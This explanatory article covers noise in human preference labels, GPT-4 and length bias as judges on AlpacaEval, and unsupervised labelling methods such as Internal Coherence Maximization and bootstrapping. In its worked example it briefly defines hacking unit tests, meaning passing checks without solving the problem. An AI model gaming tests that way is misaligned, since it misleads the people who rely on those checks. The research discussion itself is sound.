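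The bound also helps decide whether to collect several votes per item or label more items. A majority of three has an edge of 0.66, so a learner needs $1/0.66^2 \approx 2.3$ times as many majority labels as clean ones. Each majority label takes three votes, which makes about 6.9 votes for every clean label. With single votes, the learner needs only 4.4. If votes are the main expense and new items are cheap, as they are when language models write the replies, it is better to collect single votes on more items.

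The same arithmetic applies to a test set whose only purpose is to rank two models. Repeated votes are still worth the money when developers want to estimate the noise and the ceiling, or to find the items on which people are split. They also help when the number of demonstrations is fixed. A developer who can fit only 160 items into a prompt will do better if 83% of the labels are right than if 74% are.

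Angluin and Laird's learner treats every label as correct and picks the rule that fits them best. *Label Noise* (2024) proves that this approach is close to the best possible in the worst case for a broader range of noise, and gives conditions under which a learner will reach the right rule with enough data. It also reports that a simple classifier, trained without noise correction on features that a network had learned without labels, achieved the best result on the CIFAR-N challenge, which uses images with noisy human labels.

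A model trained on noisy labels can be more accurate than the labels themselves. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) cites an early example from psychology. Goldberg found in 1970 that a model fitted to experts' predictions, rather than to the true outcomes, could predict new cases better than the experts did. A simple model can't reproduce an expert's day-to-day inconsistency, so it keeps the expert's general policy and loses some of the noise.

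### Random error and systematic error

*Random error* in labels varies from vote to vote, so it shrinks when researchers pool votes. *Systematic error* repeats in the same direction, so pooling doesn't remove it. For example, a voter who occasionally presses the wrong button makes random errors. A voter who always mistakes a confident tone for accuracy makes systematic errors, and if the other voters do the same, asking more of them won't help.

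*AlpacaEval* has a table, first published in 2023, that separates the two to some extent. Three of its rows are especially useful here:

| Labeller | Match with human majority | "Bias" | "Variance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human vote | 65.7% | 0 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 28.4 | 14.6 |
| Always the longer reply | 62.2% | 37.8 | 0 |

The table uses both quoted terms in unusual senses. "Variance" is the percentage of the time that one label differs from the majority of three other labels by the same kind of labeller. For people it is 100 minus 65.7, or 34.3. For GPT-4 it is how often the model departs from its own usual answer. AlpacaEval runs GPT-4 at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its output, so much of this inconsistency probably comes from the toolkit shuffling the order of the two replies.

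A labeller's "bias" is the percentage of items on which the most common of its four labels differs from the most common of the four human labels. In statistics, bias usually means the distance between an average and the truth, but here the most common human label stands in for the truth. People have a bias of zero by definition because they are compared with themselves, so this method cannot detect their systematic errors.

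AlpacaEval's developers say that GPT-4's bias of 28.4 is probably too high, because the human majority it is measured against is also noisy. GPT-4's usual answer may therefore be wrong on fewer than 28.4% of items. If all items are equally hard and human voters are right 74% of the time, even a perfect labeller would have a "bias" of 17, so errors in the human labels could account for more than half of GPT-4's figure.

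The edge formula can turn GPT-4's match rate into an estimate of its accuracy. If GPT-4 has an edge $g$ and its errors are independent of the voters' errors, then

$$\frac{1 + gD}{2} = 0.692$$

With $D = 0.66$, this gives $g \approx 0.58$, or an accuracy of about 79%. A single GPT-4 label is then more accurate than one human vote (74%) but less accurate than the majority of three (83%). The main advantage of a consistent labeller is that it can be more accurate than one person without having better judgement than a group, because a single person's vote includes their slips and distractions.

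The five-point advantage over a single vote is uncertain because it comes from a gap of only 3.5 points in the match rates. Pooling several GPT-4 labels can improve accuracy a little. The most common of four GPT-4 labels matches the human majority 71.6% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 83%, the same as three human votes. At the prices in the table, four GPT-4 labels on each of 1,000 examples cost about $54, compared with $900 for three human votes on each.

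Pooling has removed most of GPT-4's inconsistency by this point, and the remaining errors are mainly systematic, so more GPT-4 labels would change little. More human votes would keep helping as long as people's errors are independent. The majority of five people would already reach 88%.

The difference matters even more in training. With enough examples, a model trained on votes that are wrong 26% of the time can still learn the right rule, if the errors are random. It cannot do this with labels that are consistently wrong on 17% of items, because it learns the errors as part of the pattern. A consistent labeller should therefore be most useful when labels are scarce, since random noise does the most damage then. Its advantage could disappear when there are many thousands of human votes.

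In an experiment consistent with this, Dubois and colleagues trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning on preferences over replies to about 10,000 instructions. Crowd workers then compared its replies with those of a reference model. The chatbot won 44% of comparisons before this training, 50% after training on preferences from a single consistent GPT-4 annotator, 55% after training on human votes, and 43% after training on preferences from a deliberately noisy pool of simulated annotators.

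The human votes were far less consistent than GPT-4's labels (a "variance" of about 35, against 10 for this prompt), yet they produced the better chatbot. With 10,000 pairs, the learner may have averaged out much of the noise. But the judges came from the same kind of crowd as the voters, so shared habits could also explain the result, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The noisy pool also included models weaker than GPT-4, so noise alone doesn't explain its poor result.

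### When voters share a bias

The row for "always the longer reply" shows how much a shared habit could distort these estimates. This rule ignores the content of both replies and never changes its answer, yet it matches the human majority 62.2% of the time, only 3.5 points less often than a human vote does. The formula for independent errors would give it an accuracy of 68%.

That is plausible if longer replies are better that often, perhaps because they contain more useful detail. AlpacaEval's developers are sceptical because their crowd workers tended to favour style, such as length and lists, over factual accuracy. They suspect that their annotation process caused much of this. Workers who earn 25 cents a pair have little reason to check facts, whereas they can judge length at a glance.

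Language models also tend to choose longer replies. When one reply was clearly longer, people chose it 64% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 68% of the time. Llama 3 70B, an open model added later to AlpacaEval's table, chose it 79% of the time. Llama 3 also matched the human majority 67.5% of the time, more often than a single human vote did, but some of these matches may be cases where it made the same mistake as the voters.

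A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that length has nothing to do with quality, so the longer reply is better exactly half the time. Let voters have an edge $d_L$ when the longer reply is better and $d_S$ when the shorter one is. To reproduce the human figures, the two edges have to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d_L - d_S}{4} = 0.64, \qquad \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d_L D_L + d_S D_S}{4} = 0.657$$

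where $D_L$ and $D_S$ are the matching edges for a majority of three. The solution is that a voter is right about 85% of the time when the longer reply is better, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one is. The match rates and length preferences of the other labellers then determine their accuracies in the same way:

| Labeller | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if all share a taste for length |
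|---|---|---|
| One human vote | 74% | 71% |
| Majority of three people | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77% | 64% |
| Always the longer reply | 68% | 50% |

GPT-4 still beats a single human vote and loses to three, although the gaps are a little smaller. Llama 3 had appeared more accurate than one person but is now much less accurate, because much of its agreement with people came from choosing the same long replies. A consistent labeller therefore beats a single vote only if its match rate reflects good judgement rather than a habit it shares with the voters.

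The figures are rough because AlpacaEval measured preferences for length only on pairs that differ by more than 30 characters, whereas the match rates cover all pairs. The calculation therefore predicts that the longer-reply rule matches the majority 67% of the time, but the actual rate is 62.2%. Fitting the human edges to 62.2% instead moves the accuracies by up to about three points and leaves their order unchanged. The assumption that length is worthless matters more, because the better longer replies really are, the closer the true accuracies will be to the first column.

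Some evidence suggests that the human votes reflect much more than length. AlpacaEval's developers ranked nine chatbots by how often each labeller preferred their replies, and compared each ranking with the human one. GPT-4's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, while the ranking by length had only 0.27. These correlations are imprecise with just nine chatbots, as the developers note, but the difference is large. The match rates, 69.2% and 62.2%, are much closer. Random errors largely cancel when a ranking combines hundreds of votes, so the ranking mostly reflects what the voters consistently prefer.

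A consistent preference for length can still change a model's score a lot. In the second version of AlpacaEval, a variant of GPT-4 judges the replies, and the baseline model wins 50% of comparisons against itself. Its win rate rose to 64% when the developers told it to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 23% when they told it to be concise while giving all the necessary information. The developers now correct for length by estimating what the judge would have preferred if both replies had been equally long.

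When most people would make the same error, collecting more votes makes the labels more consistent but also more likely to be wrong. If 60% of people would choose the wrong reply in a pair because it is longer, one vote is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three 65% of the time, and a majority of nine 73% of the time.

More training data doesn't solve the problem either. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of items, all of which should be labeled "positive". The first kind makes up 10% of the data and is mislabeled 60% of the time. The second makes up the other 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The true rule, which calls everything positive, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls the first kind negative disagrees with only 47.2%, so a learner that looks for the best fit will choose the wrong rule, and more data makes that choice more likely. An average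 error rate below one half isn't enough when most labels on one kind of item are wrong.

Angluin and Laird point out that such a learner does find the best description of the labels. That is a failure only if voters can be wrong about which reply is better.

Xu and colleagues derived two limits on accuracy that can be calculated from agreement when nobody knows the true labels. The average accuracy of human annotators can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, provided that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. A model's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the pooled human label, provided that when the pooled label is wrong, the model gives the right label more often than it repeats the error. If the lower limit for the model exceeds the upper limit for people, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. By this test,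 they concluded that some models had probably already overtaken people at judging sentiment and language inference.

The test can't determine whether GPT-4 is more accurate than a person on AlpacaEval's votes. The match rate of 65.7% implies that two voters agree on 61% to 66% of items, depending on how unevenly difficulty is spread across them. The average voter's accuracy could then be as high as 78% to 81%, while GPT-4's guaranteed accuracy is only about 69%, or 72% for its pooled labels. The estimate that GPT-4 is more accurate than a single vote (79% versus 74%) requires the stronger assumption that their errors are independent.

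When voters make the same mistakes, they agree more often, which raises the upper limit. That limit is still valid but less informative. The lower limit, however, can be wrong. For example, if length is unrelated to quality, always choosing the longer reply is right only half the time, but the lower limit calculated from its match rate would be 62.2%. The lower limit fails here because the rule tends to repeat the voters' mistakes on the items where length misled them.

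AlpacaFarm's worker selection makes independence a little less likely still. During the project, Dubois and colleagues compared each worker's votes with GPT-4's and found one worker who agreed with it only about 50% of the time, no more often than random votes would. They stopped working with this person and removed the votes. This was reasonable, since the worker was probably careless. But it also means the human votes were filtered partly by agreement with GPT-4, which slightly raised GPT-4's match rate with people.

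## How a model can label a dataset without human answers

Chat models such as GPT-4 label consistently, but they learned to do so partly from human ratings, which base models are not trained on. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a base model to label a whole dataset without human answers by searching for labels that fit one another. This assumes the model has already learned concepts such as helpfulness from its training text and only needs to apply one of them consistently to every item.

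In work on language models, "self-consistency" often means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Wen and colleagues used that technique for one of their comparisons, sampling ten labels per item from GPT-4o and keeping the majority label. Repeated sampling removes some of a model's randomness on a single item, but it can't reveal that the model judged one pair of replies by their detail and the next by their brevity. ICM uses a different kind of self-consistency, searching for labels that fit together across items.

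### Scoring a set of labels

Suppose a dataset $D$ has $N$ items, where item $x_i$ carries the label $y_i$, either "True" or "False". The first part of ICM's score is *mutual predictability*:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the base model, and $D \setminus (x_i, y_i)$ is the dataset without item $i$. To compute one term, a program puts all the other items and their labels into the prompt as demonstrations, adds item $i$ without its label, and reads the probability the model assigns to $y_i$. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the total is 0 if the model assigns every label a probability of 1 given the rest. A label with a probability of 0.95 lowers the total by 0.05, one with 0.5 by 0.69, and one with 0.05 by 3.0.

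A model can easily guess each label from the others when they all follow a single standard it can recognise, but not when they switch between standards for no visible reason.

The second part of the score counts logical contradictions:

$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_{i} \sum_{j} c_{ij}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the labels on items $i$ and $j$ contradict each other and 0 otherwise. (The paper describes $c$ as a consistency check, but the score subtracts the total, so 1 must mean a contradiction.) The researchers supply the rules. On GSM8K, two solutions to the same problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ. On Alpaca, each pair of replies yields two items, one claiming that A is better than B and the other the reverse, and these can't both be true.

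The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

This $\alpha$ is a weight, unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement statistic. Wen and colleagues start with a weight of 50. The double sum counts each contradictory pair twice, so a pair lowers the score by 2 points, the same as a fall of 0.04 in mutual predictability. Raising the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.94 would make up for it. The penalty is therefore too weak to keep contradictions out, and ICM repairs them in a separate step.

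### A worked example

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing the checks without solving the problem.) Four labels of two kinds can be combined in 16 ways. The rule that "A over B" and "B over A" cannot both be true leaves nine:

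| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | More harmless according to these labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | True | Honesty; correct code |
| True | False | True | False | Lying; hacking tests |
| False | True | True | False | Honesty; hacking tests |
| True | False | False | True | Lying; correct code |
| False | True | False | False | Honesty; neither way of coding |
| True | False | False | False | Lying; neither way of coding |
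| False | False | False | True | Neither honesty nor lying; correct code |
| False | False | True | False | Neither honesty nor lying; hacking tests |
| False | False | False | False | Neither, in both comparisons |

The paper also concludes that the two labels in each pair must differ, which leaves only the first four rows. This conclusion requires a second assumption, that there are no ties.

All four rows are logically consistent, so the choice among them depends on mutual predictability. The third and fourth rows mix two standards, so the labels in one pair are a poor guide to those in the other. The first two rows each follow one standard, and they are equally regular because the second is the first with every label reversed. The first row scores higher because the model also uses the wording of the claims. A model trained on ordinary text will give "honesty is more harmless than lying"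 a good chance of being true before it sees any labels. People therefore still influence the result without labelling anything, because they write the claims and choose a word like "harmless".

Some invented probabilities show how the scores might compare with $\alpha = 50$, if the two labels in a pair must differ:

| Labels 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | $\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
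|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.98 | −0.08 | 4 | −8.0 |

The sensible labels score much higher than the reversed and mixed ones, but lower than a set in which everything is labeled true, even after the penalty for two contradictory pairs.

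### The same label for every item

Something like the last row happens in practice. Language models continue patterns, so if every demonstration in a prompt ends with "True", the model will give "True" a high probability for the next item almost regardless of its content. Each label is then highly predictable from the others, although the labels carry no information about the items.

Wen and colleagues tested this by running ICM without the consistency rules. On Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, this rarely happened, and accuracy was only moderately lower. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that the text of a factual claim influences the model's choice of label enough to outweigh a pattern of identical labels, while the text of two chatbot replies doesn't.

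*Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov et al., 2025) reports the same collapse in its own method, which also chooses the answers to many items jointly. In that method's objective, each answer depends only on the answers before it, so the collapse doesn't come from ICM's circular arrangement, in which every label supports every other.

They prevented it without any logical rule, by rewarding the model for using all the answers about equally often. The added term is the entropy of the average prediction,

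$$\mathcal{R} = -\sum_{y} \bar{p}(y) \log \bar{p}(y)$$

where $\bar{p}(y)$ is the average probability of answer $y$ over the dataset. It is largest when all answers are equally common. With this term, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its own feedback raised accuracy by an average of 23 points over 13 language tasks, compared with asking the model without demonstrations.

On Alpaca, ICM's logical rule has much the same effect as a reward for balance. If the two claims about each pair of replies get opposite labels, exactly half of all labels are "True", and the model has no majority label to copy. But on a task where only one claim in twenty is true, a reward for balance would push the model towards too many "True" labels, while a logical rule holds whatever the proportion of true claims.

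*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search*, ICM's forerunner, which uses logical rules but not mutual predictability. It trains a small classifier on a model's internal activations to assign confident, opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. The method beat prompting without demonstrations by four points on average, but many features other than truth also flip between a statement and its negation, which is why Wen and colleagues added mutual predictability.

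### How the search works

No computer can score every possible set of labels. The 2,048 training items in Alpaca allow $2^{2048}$ combinations, a number with more than 600 digits. ICM instead uses a search modelled on *simulated annealing*, a method that accepts some changes for the worse early on, so as not to get stuck, and becomes stricter over time:

1. Pick eight items, label them at random, and repair any contradictions.
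2. Sample an item, which may or may not have a label already. Unlabelled items that a rule connects to labelled ones get a much higher weight, for example 100 times the usual one.
3. Give the item the label that the model finds likeliest in view of all the other labels.
4. Repair contradictions. For each contradictory pair, try the combinations that the rules allow and take the one with the highest $U$.
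5. Compare the new score with the old one. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell, keep the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) difference in score and $T$ is the current temperature.
6. Lower the temperature and return to step 2.

Starting the search with eight labels is a compromise. In preliminary experiments, starting with a label on every item often trapped the search in a bad solution, while starting with none gave the model too little context to infer the task. The eight initial labels don't have to be correct. When Wen and colleagues made all of them wrong in a test on TruthfulQA with a small Llama model, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search can return to an item and relabel it.

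Repairing contradictions before scoring also helps to correct early mistakes. Suppose the search has wrongly labelled "A is better than B" as true and now reaches "B is better than A". The most likely label for the new claim may also be "True". If the search scored the contradiction immediately, it might reject the new label and keep the old mistake. With the repair step, it can flip the old label first. However, the printed algorithm makes a repair only if this raises the score, so some contradictions can remain.

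The temperature at step $n$ is

$$T = \max\left(0.01,\; \frac{10}{1 + 0.99 \ln n}\right)$$

The temperature starts at 10 and falls to about 1.1 after 4,000 steps. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and a 1% chance at that point. In practice, the temperature never reaches its floor of 0.01 because the logarithm grows so slowly.

Even a correct label can lower the score. Each new label adds the logarithm of a probability below 1, which is negative, so the sum falls unless the new example makes the existing labels more predictable. At $\alpha = 50$, a new label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points. If there are already 100 labels, it can offset this by raising the probability of each one by about a tenth of a percent. A large $\alpha$ favours labels that help to predict the rest, but it also makes the search reject many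 labels, and Wen and colleagues reduced $\alpha$ to 20 or 30 when the search became too slow. In a trial with 128 items, the search took an average of 2.0 steps per item on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K.

This version of ICM needs all the labelled items to fit into one prompt. For longer texts and larger datasets, Wen and colleagues replace the prompt with fine-tuning. They first have the model label everything, then divide the items into several groups. For each group, they fine-tune the model on all the other groups and use the fine-tuned model to relabel that group. They keep items connected by a rule in the same group, because a model trained on "A is better than B" could infer the answer to "B is better than A". Where the new labels contradict each other, they keep the most confident one and change the others to match. For a dataset of nearly 400,000 chatbot comparisons,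 they used ICM on 6,000 and trained a reward model on those labels to label the rest.

### Bootstrapping

ICM takes a lot of compute because each step recomputes mutual predictability, which requires one run of the model for every item labelled so far. Labelling $n$ items therefore takes at least about $n^2/2$ runs, which is about 33,000 for 256 items and 500,000 for 1,000. Items that need more than one step add to this total. The prompts also get longer as the labelled set grows.

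In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested whether simpler methods would work as well. Their main method is *bootstrapping*, in which a model's predictions from one round become the demonstrations for the next. The model first labelled a random part of the training set without demonstrations. The researchers then drew eight of these predictions, four "True" and four "False", as demonstrations for labelling another random part. They put 128 of the second-round labels into the prompt for the test items. When they fine-tuned instead, they added a round with 32 demonstrations and trained on the resulting labels.

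The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of items. On four H200 GPUs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model took hours to label 256 items with ICM. Bootstrapping with up to 128 demonstrations took it about 40 minutes for 1,000 items, and with up to 32 demonstrations it took a few minutes.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why the two methods might find similar labels. Suppose that each label depends only on the labels before it:

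$$\chi(D) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P_\theta\big(y_n \mid x_n,\; (x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_{n-1}, y_{n-1})\big)$$

This sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the labels, by the chain rule of probability. A simple form of bootstrapping adds each new answer to the prompt for the next one, and so draws whole sets of labels roughly in proportion to that joint probability. ICM maximises a closely related sum, in which the probability of each label depends on the later labels as well as the earlier ones. The argument rests on the assumption that the order of the demonstrations doesn't matter, which is only approximately true of language models.

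Shrivastava and colleagues then combined bootstrapping with the repair of contradictions. They used the model's *truth score* for each item, which *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines as the log probability of a positive answer minus that of a negative one. On Alpaca, they labelled the claim with the higher truth score in each pair "True" and its mirror image "False". A model that leans towards "True" may score "A is better than B" at 2.0 and "B is better than A" at 1.2, and so accept both. Comparing the scores cancels this lean and leaves the model's preference for A. On GSM8K, they labelled the solution with the highest truth score "True" if that score was above zero, along with any others that reached the same final answer. They labelled all other solutions to the problem "False".

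They measured success as the share of a gap:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy without any labels}}{\text{accuracy with gold labels} - \text{accuracy without any labels}}$$

If a model scores 50% without labels, 70% with gold labels and 67% with its own, it has recovered 85% of the gap between the first two scores. Across Alpaca, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, bootstrapping with repairs recovered 83–100% of the gap when the labels were used as demonstrations in a prompt, and 91–99% when they were used for fine-tuning. Prompts with random labels recovered 53–93%, which makes these figures less remarkable. A variant that carried forward only the most confident predictions helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but with more rounds it was hardly better than ordinary bootstrapping.

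The TruthfulQA figures also need a caveat, because the consistency rule used there relies on human answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary of their paper, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe the rule as forbidding two different answers to the same question from both being correct. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, however, the rule actually used comes from the gold labels. Answers with the same gold label must receive the same label, and answers with different gold labels must receive different ones. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all count as wrong answers, so the rule requires the model to label all four true or all four false. Since London, Rome and Moscow are obviously capitals, the model correctly labels Saint Petersburg false without knowing anything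 about its size. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule for comparability, so their figures have the same problem. The rules for Alpaca and GSM8K don't leak gold labels in this way.

The two groups disagree about which part of ICM matters most. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability, because removing the consistency rules often left the best runs as accurate as before and mainly made collapse more likely. Shrivastava and colleagues found bootstrapping and consistency the most useful parts. On Alpaca and GSM8K, labelling the items without demonstrations, repairing the contradictions and fine-tuning on the result was almost enough. A researcher who had mentored the follow-up work also reported, in an online discussion of Wen and colleagues' paper, becoming more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential. But bootstrapping uses earlier labels to choose each new one, which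 tends to make the labels mutually predictable anyway. The experiments show that a developer can do without ICM's explicit score and compute-intensive search, but they leave open whether labels that fail to predict one another would be as useful.

All of these results come from training sets of about 2,000 items. When Shrivastava and colleagues used the much larger sets available for Alpaca and GSM8K, up to about 30,000 items, fine-tuning on the dataset's own labels gained about ten points. The unsupervised methods gained less, and usually nothing. Some runs collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Generating one fixed set of labels in advance prevented the collapse, but the extra data still brought no improvement. The researchers argue that a model learns new things during a long training run, while self-generated labels can only bring out what it has already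 learned. Extra data also wouldn't remove systematic errors in the model's own labels.

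## Why consistent labels can make better demonstrations

Labels that add nothing to a model's knowledge can still be more useful to it than votes from people. This is partly because a model gets several things from a demonstration, and the correct label is often the least important of them.

### What a demonstration can do

A demonstration can show the format of a task, such as a query and two replies followed by "True" or "False". It can also point the model to a concept it already has, so that it judges the replies by helpfulness rather than grammar. Or it can teach something new, such as one company's rule that no reply may exceed 200 words. Labels must be mostly right to teach something new, but to show the format they only have to be permitted words.

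*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gave early evidence that correct labels matter little. It compared gold labels with randomly chosen ones, using 16 demonstrations per prompt and six language models, the largest being GPT-3. Over 26 datasets (six for the largest models), random labels generally lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. Scores fell more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, when the texts in the demonstrations were replaced with unrelated sentences. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. Performance depended on the demonstrations showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were allowed, but hardly on which answer went with which text.

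Larger models make more use of the labels. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguished *task recognition*, in which demonstrations remind a model of a task it knows, from *task learning*, in which it picks up a new mapping from texts to labels. To isolate task learning, they replaced labels such as "positive" with arbitrary numbers. Scores with gold labels rose with model size and the number of demonstrations, while scores with random labels stayed about the same. Given 32 demonstrations, the largest models did better with correctly assigned numbers than with random labels in plain words, so they must have been learning from how texts and labels were paired. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 160 demonstrations, as in the Alpaca experiments, ought to do the same.

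Labels that are consistently wrong can do much more harm than random ones. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct eight classification tasks. It averaged 69.5% without demonstrations, 79.3% with eight correct ones, and 52.8% with eight that had systematically swapped labels. On film reviews, its score fell from 92.4% without demonstrations to 48.4% with swapped labels, and it followed the swap about half the time. Other models handle swapped labels better. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models learned them from demonstrations on tasks about the meaning of a given text.

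### One rule or no rule

The contrast between swapped and random labels suggests a first explanation for the advantage of consistent labels. Consistent labels point to a single rule, while noisy ones may resemble no rule at all. A common way to make this precise treats demonstrations as evidence about which concept is in play. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write it in the usual Bayesian form. For a rule $R$ and the alternative $C$ that the labels are coin flips,

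$$\log\frac{P(R \mid \text{labels})}{P(C \mid \text{labels})} = \log\frac{P(R)}{P(C)} + \log\frac{P(\text{labels} \mid R)}{P(\text{labels} \mid C)}$$

The first term on the right is what the learner believed beforehand, and the second is the evidence from the labels.

Suppose a learner sees 16 examples and expects labels to follow the rule with probability $r$. If $k$ of the labels are flipped, the evidence for the rule over coin flips is

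$$(16-k)\ln r + k \ln(1-r) - 16 \ln 0.5$$

The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The following table compares a strict learner, which expects labels to follow the rule 95% of the time, with a tolerant one, which expects 75%:

| Flipped labels | Strict learner (5% noise) | Tolerant learner (25% noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | +10.3 | +6.5 |
| 2 of 16 | +4.4 | +4.3 |
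| 4 of 16 | −1.5 | +2.1 |
| 8 of 16 | −13.3 | −2.3 |

With no flipped labels, the strict learner's odds favor the rule over coin flips by about 10 nats, or nearly 30,000 to 1. Four flipped labels are enough to make its odds favor coin flips by about 1.5 nats, while the tolerant learner's odds still favor the rule by about 2 nats.

Four flips in 16 is close to the 26% error rate estimated earlier for a single preference vote. More labels of the same quality wouldn't make the strict learner accept the rule. With 160 labels, 26% of them wrong, it would reject the rule by about 20 nats, while the tolerant learner would accept it by about 19.

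The noise levels in this illustration are invented, and a real language model may behave like neither learner. Bigelow and colleagues also find that evidence from demonstrations adds up less than linearly, so the actual differences would be smaller. The illustration also leaves out the learner's prior odds. If these were 100 to 1 in favour of the rule (4.6 nats), even the strict learner would keep the rule after four flips. Every Alpaca item contains the words "more helpful and harmless", so a model may need little further evidence of what the task is.

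Results are mixed on how much noise in the prompt models can tolerate. In *From Compression to Expression* (2025), performance held up until about 40% of the demonstrations were noisy, then fell quickly. At 100% noise in that paper, labels are unrelated to the inputs, so 40% noise on a true-or-false task would mean about 20% wrong labels. In a toy setting, *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on clean test items with 20% of the prompt's labels flipped, and good results even at 40%. But in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), where models had to infer a mathematical function from 39 examples, adding noise to just 10 of them made performance significantly worse. Perhaps correct examples can outweigh a flipped category, whereas an error in a number shifts the whole fitted curve.

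*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) raises a more basic objection to the Bayesian picture. Six base models had to label short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", the models recognised dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. Liu then used assorted nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", as labels. The models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner would treat such labels as uninformative and fall back on what it knows about dogs.

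That isn't decisive, because a Bayesian learner could also conclude that answers on this task come from a list of nonsense words. But it does show that the labels in a prompt first fix the set of possible answers, which an explanation based only on choosing between a rule and coin flips leaves out. It also fits with how ICM's search can collapse into a single label. The model may still have information about the right answer in such cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, Liu could read the correct animal from the middle layers almost every time, although later layers overrode it.

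### Errors the model would make anyway

A model's labels also differ from people's votes in the errors they contain. When a model labels a dataset, it makes the errors it would make anyway. If it already overrates confident replies, a label that overrates another one matches that bias and does little further harm. Voters can mislabel any item, including many that the model would have judged correctly.

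Wen and colleagues tested whether Llama might simply be robust to label noise, in which case any reasonably accurate labels would do as well as ICM's. They built a second set of labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with the errors placed at random, and used each set as demonstrations in many-shot prompts. ICM's labels always did substantially better. Wen and colleagues guess that this is because ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of what is correct.

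The result fits both that explanation and the first one. Random flips add errors where the model would have been right, and they also disrupt the pattern the labels follow. On a task like Alpaca, they could break the stated logical rule by marking both "A is better" and "B is better" as true.

Another difficulty is that the accuracies are equal only when measured against gold labels. Suppose a model's labels for Alpaca are right 80% of the time, the single votes used as gold labels are right 74% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model's labels then match 64% of the votes. To produce random errors at the same measured accuracy, a researcher would flip 36% of the votes, which would leave only 57% of the labels right, compared with 80% of the model's. This is less of a problem on GSM8K, where anyone can check the labels by redoing the arithmetic.

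Labels from a different model help separate the two explanations a little. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on GPT-4o's majority labels for Alpaca, it scored 65.2%, about the same as with human votes (65.5%) and below the 68.0% it reached with ICM's labels. GPT-4o's majority labels should contain few random slips, so avoiding such slips doesn't seem to be enough on its own, and it may matter that the model learns from its own labels. But ICM's higher score could also come from its repair of contradictions between mirror-image claims, or GPT-4o's labels may have been less accurate.

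The equal-accuracy test may be hard to repeat. Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM's published code on Alpaca, using settings that ICM's developers had confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 items.

### Random labels in an Alpaca prompt

Shrivastava and colleagues' own experiments are harder to reconcile with either explanation, at least for prompts. They put examples with random labels in front of each test item. On Alpaca, prompting with just one such example came within one point of few-shot prompting with gold labels, even though a single label has no others to be consistent with and a random one is wrong half the time. Using more gold labels brought no real gain over random ones either.

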